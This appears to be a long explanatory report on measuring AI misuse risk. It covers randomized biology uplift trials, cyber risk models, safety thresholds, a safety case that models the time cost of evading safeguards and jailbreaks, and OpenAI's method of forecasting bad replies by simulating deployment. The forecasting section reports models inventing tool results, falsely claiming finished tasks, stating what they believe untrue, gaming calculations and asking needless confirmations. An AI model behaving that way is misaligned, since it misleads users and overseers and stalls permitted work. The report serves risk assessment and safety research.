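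A week later, NCSC responded to AISI's test in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that the progress of the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. The November statement was about attacks already under way, while the December one was about what attackers may be able to do next. A company that read only the November statement might only fix its known weaknesses.

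### A randomized trial with novices

On a cyber range the model does all the work. Making a biological weapon takes physical work, so a chatbot can contribute only by making a person better at it. To measure this, researchers run *human uplift studies*. For a given task and group of people,

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Some studies divide the two chances instead of subtracting them.

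Test questions are a poor substitute for a trial of what people can do with a model. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but this did not show whether a beginner would know what to ask the model, notice its mistakes or have the manual skill to follow its advice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to take part for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked without human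 guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

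The interval is wide because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they devised after seeing the data. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that success was 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. People with AI also tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step.

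Active Site says the result gives it some confidence that AI did not have a large effect. Whether that is right depends on whether "large" refers to the ratio between the success rates with and without AI or to the difference between them. Before the trial, experts and forecasters with strong records predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished. Only four did, so that forecast was clearly too high. But the forecast ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so AI might multiply a novice's chances by about as much as the forecasters expected and still leave them low. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey and how the results changed the respondents' views of biological risk.

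Estimating harm requires the difference between success rates with and without AI. For the three core tasks, Hong and colleagues' model gives a ratio of 1.32 between the two rates, with an upper limit of 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a ratio of 1.32 would mean about two more successes per hundred people, and a ratio of 2.35 about nine more.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to uplift. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. On the one task Hong and colleagues checked, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed.

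### Larger effects on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same month, found much greater uplift on tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. In the study, 57 biology novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, for up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts without AI for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

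The comparison with experts may overstate how well the novices did, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Some participants had also tested AI models or written prompts for them before, so they were probably better at getting useful answers than most beginners. Even so, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices must sometimes have failed to ask for a good answer or to recognise one.

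Both studies used o3, Claude Opus 4 and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 series, so the models can't explain much of the difference in results. The tasks can explain more of it, because a novice can complete a written task by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the model's advice. A single uplift figure for o3 couldn't reflect both a fourfold improvement and no detectable improvement.

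In a much smaller pilot test of practical skill at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a standard task to ten employees with no laboratory experience. All ten had internet access, and five could also use an OpenAI model. As reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The paper says that four people with AI and three without it had succeeded after a second attempt, but its account of the second attempts implies that only two without AI succeeded. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to narrow the gap between the groups.

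Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task in their pilot was too easy, because a trial cannot detect much uplift if most people succeed without AI. Active Site had the opposite problem, with tasks so hard that almost nobody finished. Both designs lose information if researchers count only completions. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing an earlier one. They also argue that, because people vary so much, uplift studies should give up formal significance tests and aim for detailed description. That seems right for a study of ten people, but a regulator deciding whether a model needs safeguards will still want an estimate with a margin of error.

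### Wrong advice from mid-2025 models

Some commentators took Active Site's result as evidence that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire only by practice, which a chatbot cannot easily pass on. If that is right, better models will change little. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough, in which case the result may already be out of date.

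SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research organisation RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on a task that began with some planning on a computer, the kind of work where a model should be most useful. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials seemed to have planned correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

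The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several options that happened to include the right one, and then used a wrong one. In their last attempt, 27 people followed a plan that could not have worked, and four more had the right materials but the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the manual stage was up to 41%, not 21%. The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice.

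If all 60 people had planned correctly and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The reanalysis also covers only one of the three core tasks, and more than half of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill mattered too. But this was the only one of the five tasks that the AI group completed less often than the internet group, as we would expect if the AI group had been following bad advice.

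Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. The lack of a significant effect in Active Site's trial is therefore a finding about mid-2025 models, and it isn't a sound basis for predicting the uplift from a model released in late 2026. But better advice on old questions is only evidence about the model, and doesn't show how many more novices would succeed with it. Only another trial could measure that, and no public trial of similar size seems to have used 2026 models.

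Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, discusses this delay in an essay for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Developers have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmarks that developers run on each new model still predict what people can do with it. The main constraint is a shortage of people able to run such trials. This one took four people more than a year of dedicated work. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti estimates for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark.

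The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a worrying trial result, and a company can't do this once it has published a model's weights. Righetti also advises developers to build safeguards before any trial shows they are needed, because good ones can take months to develop. Some developers have already acted on trial results. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in its own tests with novices, and that this contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

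### Whom the participants stand for

A trial measures uplift among its participants. In Active Site's trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, and half came from fields related to biology. They had volunteered, agreed to follow safety rules, and were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the programme. Few people who want to make a biological weapon are likely to resemble these participants, and they would be working in different circumstances.

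| In Active Site's trial | For someone planning an attack | Likely effect on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supplied the laboratory and materials | The person has to obtain them without attracting attention | Lower |
| Participants did each task separately | The person has to combine the steps into one project | Lower |
| Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and could not study at home | The person may have years | Higher |
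| Participants could not ask anyone for help | The person may recruit someone with experience | Higher |
| The AI had no safety classifiers | A public chatbot may have them, but an open model need not | Lower or unchanged |

Most of these differences would affect people with and without AI alike, so they bear more directly on the chance of success than on uplift. They could still change uplift, because someone who cannot obtain materials gains little from good advice about using them, while someone with two years to practise may learn to spot a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Righetti adds that a trial measures a model's capability together with the participants' ability to use it, and that many people may be slow to learn. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped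 a model see what had gone wrong.

The safety classifiers in the table are programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. The trial ran without them, so it came closer to measuring what a person could do with a stolen model, an open model or a successful jailbreak than with an ordinary account. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used models with safeguards, yet 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Those models date from 2025, before OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from flagged users. A trial would need both flagged and ordinary accounts to measure how much help flagged users can get and to cover attackers who hide their purpose.

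Both large studies also compared AI with an AI-free internet, and Active Site blocked even the AI summaries in search results. That is the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do, but neither study measured the marginal effect of releasing one more model. That effect could be close to zero if the model is only slightly better than its rivals, even though the uplift from AI as a whole is large.

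### Novices, experts and models that need no help

Some critics argue that the trial studied the wrong people. A trained biologist may lack only one or two steps, while a novice needs help with almost everything, so AI would make experts dangerous first. In their view, a trial that finds large uplift among novices will therefore give its warning too late. Righetti accepts that the trial addressed only one kind of threat and calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now. Such studies are harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

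The critics' conclusion depends partly on numbers that no trial can measure. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 novices and ten experts would attempt an attack, and that without AI each novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding and each expert a 1 in 20 chance.

| Effect of AI | Extra successes expected among 1,000 novices | Extra successes expected among ten experts |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles everyone's chances | 0.1 | 0.5 |
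| Multiplies novices' chances by ten and doubles experts' | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When AI doubles everyone's chances, experts account for five times as many extra successes as novices, although novices outnumber them a hundred to one. Novices would account for more only if AI raised their chances by a much larger factor than it raised experts' chances. This supports the critics' view that trials should include experts, but trials with novices are still useful, because a developer that tested only experts could miss a model that made the work feasible for a much larger group.

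The evidence on experts so far comes only from written work. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for hypothetical biological attacks. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. There seems to be no public trial of whether AI helps experts in the laboratory.

Active Site's data offer little direct evidence that uplift varies from person to person. Hong and colleagues looked for differences on the task with the most successes, and found no significant variation by reasoning ability or by experience with biology or AI. But the sample was too small to reveal modest differences, and nearly everyone in it was a beginner, so the analysis can't show whether experts would have gained more or less than beginners.

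More capable models may make the user's skill less important. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy without human help, so a novice who could start it running under the same conditions might do as well as an expert. Suppose such a model succeeds 95% of the time whoever starts it, while novices working without it would succeed 1% of the time and experts 60%. The uplift is then 94 percentage points for novices and 35 for experts, because the two groups differ in how well they would do without the model. Uplift therefore depends on both the model and its users, and a developer who reports it should say which users and which baseline the figure refers to.

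## Risk models that turn capability into expected harm

To get from uplift to an estimate of harm, an analyst also needs to know how many people will try to do harm, how often they will try, and how much damage they do when they succeed. A common model of misuse multiplies these three factors by the chance of success:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

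The analyst calculates the product with AI and without it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. In an invented case, 100 criminals each attempt two attacks a year:

| | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 2 | 5% | $1 million | $10 million |
| AI raises the chance of success 1.4-fold | 100 | 2 | 7% | $1 million | $14 million |
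| AI also attracts half as many actors again | 150 | 2 | 7% | $1 million | $21 million |

A trial like Active Site's can help estimate only the change from the first row to the second. Its researchers recruited the participants and set their tasks, so the trial couldn't show whether AI leads more people to attempt an attack. An analyst who relied only on such a trial would put the added harm at $4 million instead of $11 million. The other factors can also reduce the total. If victims used AI to recover faster and each success cost them only $500,000, the harm in the last row would be $10.5 million, barely more than without AI.

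### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has built detailed risk models of this kind. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that AI developers set thresholds for what an AI model can do, which is only the source of the risk. US aviation regulators instead limit how often a disaster may happen. Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

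Their method has six steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks as follows:

1. They chose nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. They divided the risk in each scenario into the four factors, and divided the chance of success further into the steps of an attack.
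3. They estimated each factor without AI, from threat reports, past cases and the advice of an expert reviewer.
4. They chose two benchmarks as indicators of what AI can do. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
5. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task.
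6. They combined the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for each factor and multiplies them. The result is a range of possible totals instead of a single figure.

Small gains on each step of an attack can compound into a large gain overall. If an attack has five steps, each with a 70% chance of success once the previous ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds about 17% of the time. If AI raises each chance by a tenth, to 77%, the whole attack succeeds about 27% of the time, which is 1.6 times as often.

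The fifth step connects capability to harm. It relies entirely on judgement because there are no data linking a benchmark score to the number of criminals or the cost of an attack. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five benchmark tasks, one scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates in the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

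The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the human experts with simulated ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Risk models multiply these quantities, so halving the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack reduces the estimated harm to an eighth. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten. The two groups therefore agreed fairly well about the probabilities, which tests and trials can inform, but disagreed about the quantities, which depend on criminals and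 their victims.

### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Phishing showed the largest relative increase. That is plausible, since AI can write personalised emails, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The phishing estimate uses skill at solving hacking puzzles as a stand-in for skill at persuasion, a limitation Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

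No single factor drove the increases. The dollar amount attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. In the invented case, the better chance of success adds $4 million if it is counted before the extra actors and $6 million if it is counted after them. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the logarithms of the changes. A 1.4-fold rise in the chance of success and a 1.5-fold rise in the number of actors then account for 45% and 55% of the increase, regardless of order.

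The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts gave a reason for this, that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall seems to come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the average used in the simulation is roughly

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

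Suppose the best guess for the damage from an attack without AI is $1 million, with a range from $0.5 million to $19.5 million and an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert thinks that AI makes no difference but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the average falls to $1 million, which cuts the estimated harm by three-quarters even though the best guess is the same. Murray and colleagues saw ranges narrow in this way in several scenarios, so the narrowing may also have made some of the seven increases look too small.

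They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the results to set priorities. It is reasonable to use the broad finding that AI can increase harm through all four factors in this way. A ranking of the nine scenarios is less reliable, because the narrowing affected some scenarios more than others. The human experts were not always consistent either. One estimated a factor at a third of its level without AI, and another gave the same estimate however difficult the benchmark task was.

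The estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, as they would with a modified open model, and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions raise the estimated harm.

### A common threshold for developers

Developers' safety thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model is expected to add. The paper proposes expected harm as a common unit. As an illustration, it estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion to the annual global cost of cybercrime, which it puts at about $500 billion without AI.

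They then multiply the added harm by a number that represents how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, lower if only vetted customers can use the model, and can be above 1 for open weights. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, rather than the $67.9 billion estimated for public access, a developer's safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. Anterola and colleagues do not claim that any existing safeguards achieve this. The $1 billion threshold comes from California law, which applies it to the damage from a single incident, so a yearly total above $1 billion made up mostly of small crimes would not meet the legal definition of a catastrophe.

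About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skilled attackers, through phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware. This share is an assumption more than a finding, because Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline for each kind of attack so that the total would come to $500 billion. Their estimate also gives defenders no benefit from AI, although they think that defensive AI is most advanced against exactly these attacks. They calculate how much this could matter:

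| Share of the low-skill harm that defensive AI prevents | Harm added per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

Even the last figure is far above $1 billion, but it depends on similar guesses about skilled attackers. For one group of them, the calculation uses Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range without active defenders, which the model completed in six of ten attempts. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied SaferAI's estimates for the steps of a ransomware attack, they got about an 8% chance of success, but they did not use that figure in the total.

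The proposed common threshold does not depend on any of these dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model completed The Last Ones at least once in a preset number of attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens. The proposal uses this test rather than Cybench because the best models already solve about 93% of Cybench. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified that model as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy, which covered Mythos Preview, had no cyber threshold. Under the common threshold, both models would have required stronger safeguards.

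The proposed trigger is therefore a capability test, and the harm estimate is used only to explain why passing it matters. This seems right for now, because an outsider can repeat the test but nobody can yet check the $67.9 billion estimate. Several models have now passed the first threshold, so the higher ones matter more. Anterola and colleagues suggest one for finding new flaws and one for breaking into well-defended networks.

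### Why biology has no figure yet

Anterola and colleagues give no estimate of harm for biological weapons. Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to correct a bad estimate against data. Sophisticated biological attacks have hardly ever happened in modern times, so there are no records of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much damage they do. Experts can still give estimates, but nobody can test them against events.

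The risk model helps explain why a large improvement in AI may have little effect. If an attack needs every stage to succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage. Suppose people already get through the planning stage 80% of the time. If AI made planning certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise by only a quarter, while doing the same for a practical stage with a 5% chance of success would raise it twentyfold. AI models already score close to the maximum on some written tests of planning, so further progress in planning may add little while the practical stages stay hard.

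Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on this for long, because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may make the practical stages easier. A stage is also less of an obstacle if there are several ways through it. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, someone who can try both has a 19% chance of getting through. An analyst who considers only one will underestimate the risk.

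### Counting harm with safeguards in place

SaferAI estimates the harm from an unprotected model. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) estimate the harm that remains after a developer adds safeguards. They calculate this as the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

In their model, safeguards work by costing attackers time. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes, adding time for each account that the product would have banned. Experts estimate how many attempts novices make in a year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), the chance of success after *t* hours of work, *p*(*t*), and how the time that people are willing to spend is distributed, *f*(*t*). Then

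expected harm = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across people who give up at different times. (The paper's formula for harm without an assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

For example, suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, and each success does $10 million of damage. Half the novices give up after 100 hours and half after 400. Each hour of work adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success without AI, and 0.04 points with an assistant that has no safeguards. If the assistant has safeguards, users spend an hour getting round them for every hour of useful help, so progress is half as fast as without them.

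| | Success after 100 hours | Success after 400 hours | Expected harm a year | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | $25 million | none |
| Unprotected assistant | 4% | 16% | $100 million | $75 million |
| Protected assistant | 2% | 8% | $50 million | $25 million |

The safeguards halve the total harm and cut the added harm by two-thirds. If users had to spend three hours evading them for every hour of help, they would progress no faster than without AI, and the assistant would add no harm. The result depends on how long evasion takes and how patient the attackers are, so a refusal rate alone is not enough to estimate it.

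Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out the chance that AI will attract more attackers. It also covers only novices who need at least two weeks to do serious harm. They also consider what happens if someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. In their simulation, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers still needed time to finish their work. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore act in time. This response would not work for harm that someone can do in a few days, or for a model whose weights are public.

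### From laboratory success to outbreaks

Forecasters can also judge directly how much a trial should change estimates of harm. Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. They were 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more.

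Parry and colleagues also asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial with newer AI models. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it, the median forecast of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the forecast. If half of the novices succeeded, the forecast rose to 1.3%.

After the real trial found no significant effect, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered a second survey. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell by only a third, even though novices with AI had succeeded less than a fifth as often as the median forecaster expected.

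Much of the risk of an outbreak probably does not depend on novices who use AI, since the survey's definition includes laboratory accidents, and experts or governments could also cause an outbreak. Suppose a share *x* of the risk is proportional to the success rate of novices with AI, and the rest is fixed. A fivefold rise in their success then multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4*x*. For the risk to rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, *x* must be about a third. The forecast for a 50% success rate, ten times the original 5%, gives a similar *x* of 0.37. The medians are therefore consistent with about a third of the risk depending on how well novices do with AI, although few of the forecasters may have reasoned this way.

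A fivefold rise in laboratory success might also lead to less than a fivefold rise in attacks by novices. People who complete the laboratory work only because AI helped them are probably less skilled than those who would have managed without it, so a larger share of them may fail later. Developers and governments might also respond to an alarming trial before 2028, for example by tightening safeguards or the screening of DNA orders. But news that novices can succeed might encourage more of them to try. The survey does not show how much weight the forecasters gave each possibility.

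The forecasters linked success in the trial more strongly to novices' ability to construct a whole virus than to outbreaks, which suggests their doubts were mostly about what happens outside the laboratory. The increase from 0.3% to 0.7% still matters. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk amounts to 400 expected deaths in one year.

### Checking the estimates against events

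Cyber risk models are easier to check, because several organisations count both the software flaws people find and those attackers exploit. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 as of 13 November. Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The company says that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws and that this share has stayed stable.

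When the share stays at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws still grows with the total, from about 670 out of 48,150 to about 1,400 out of 100,222. If the share is right, attackers had about twice as many exploited flaws to work with in 2026, even before the year was over. Google has also reported that the number of exploitations grew by almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026).

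The percentage of published flaws that are exploited can be misleading, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, deliberately omits it. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published without affecting the number exploited. Attackers have also had less time to use the most recent flaws, so the exploited share for 2026 may still rise.

The number of exploited flaws also depends on the source an analyst uses to count them. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, and saw attackers exploit eight flaws in it. None of the eight was on the US government's list of exploited flaws, so an analyst who used that list would have counted zero.

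Twice as many exploited flaws need not mean twice as much harm, because each flaw counts once however many attackers use it, and the count doesn't measure the damage they do. VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks on the OpenEMR decoys in 23 days, but they came from only 12 internet addresses and put no patient's records at risk. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that a severity score describes the flaw, but to decide which flaws to fix first, a security team also needs to know whether attackers are using them, whether its own systems are exposed, and what an attack would cost the business.

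Finding more flaws can even reduce harm if developers fix them before attackers learn of them. By July 2026, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). A VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The doubling is therefore consistent with the rise in attacks that SaferAI's models predict, but it doesn't confirm their estimates of harm.

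Figures for total losses would be a more direct check if they were precise enough. The $500 billion baseline that Anterola and colleagues use has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The harm they estimate from public access would increase that baseline by about 14%, which is too little to detect with estimates that rough. Losses reported to the FBI, which came to $16.6 billion in 2024, are far below the true total, but they could show a trend if victims report about the same share of losses each year. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues say that modellers should review a risk model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no effect appears in the yearly figures. The FBI's figures would probably show a tenfold rise, but a change in how many victims file complaints could easily hide a 14% rise.

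## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

Nobody can measure the yearly cost of cybercrime precisely enough to test a forecast of it, but a developer can count its model's bad replies once people are using the model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have tried to forecast that count before release. Their method, *deployment simulation*, gives an unreleased model real conversations that people had with its predecessor, and has it write the next reply. It has five steps:

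1. Pick messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count the share of replies that the grader marks as bad. This share is the forecast.
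5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

The mix of requests comes from people who used ChatGPT a few weeks or months earlier, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess how common each kind is.

The study covers the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The study simulated each model after the first using the openings of conversations with the previous one, so there were three releases to forecast. For each release, the graders looked for 20 kinds of bad reply. Eleven concern unsafe or forbidden content, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model hasn't.

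The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It replaced them on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's tests with hard prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other uses the previous model's rates as the forecast for the new model.

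The hard prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content. The failure rates for these changed 27 times from one model to the next, 13 of them by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the models failed none of the prompts, so the test predicted neither a rise nor a fall. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven. A developer can't know before release which changes will be this large, so accuracy over all 27 also matters. The simulation was right in 20 of them (74%) and the hard prompts in 16 (59%).

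Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very good and others were poor. The rates below are per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of bad reply | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
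| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of bad reply are over 100 times as common as others, whichever model people use. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5-fold for the simulation, and the typical error from reusing GPT-5.2's rates was about the same.

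The simulation is more useful when rates change a lot. Its forecast was closer than the old rate to the actual new rate for eight of the 11 kinds of bad reply whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and for three of the nine others. This comparison slightly favors the simulation, because the first group includes only cases where the old rate was off by at least 1.5-fold. But the simulation gave OpenAI advance warning that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, which reusing the old rate could not have done.

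On the test that OpenAI had registered in advance, the simulation did not beat the old rates. The test used a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If a forecast gives a rate *p* and the graders then find *K* bad replies among *N*, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower penalty means the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation's average penalty over the 20 kinds of bad reply was slightly higher (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). This result came largely from two common kinds, as the simulation did much worse on untrue statements of fact and better by almost as much on misstated tool results. Extremism counted for about a seventieth as much as either, so rare behaviours barely affect the score, however severe they are.

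An error in the registered figures had also favoured the simulation. OpenAI had entered GPT-5.2's rate of untrue statements as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and corrected it after seeing the outcomes. Another correction made the hard prompts a stronger baseline. The simulation still did better than the hard prompts on the average penalty (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result no longer counts as confirmatory.

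#### The twentyfold miss

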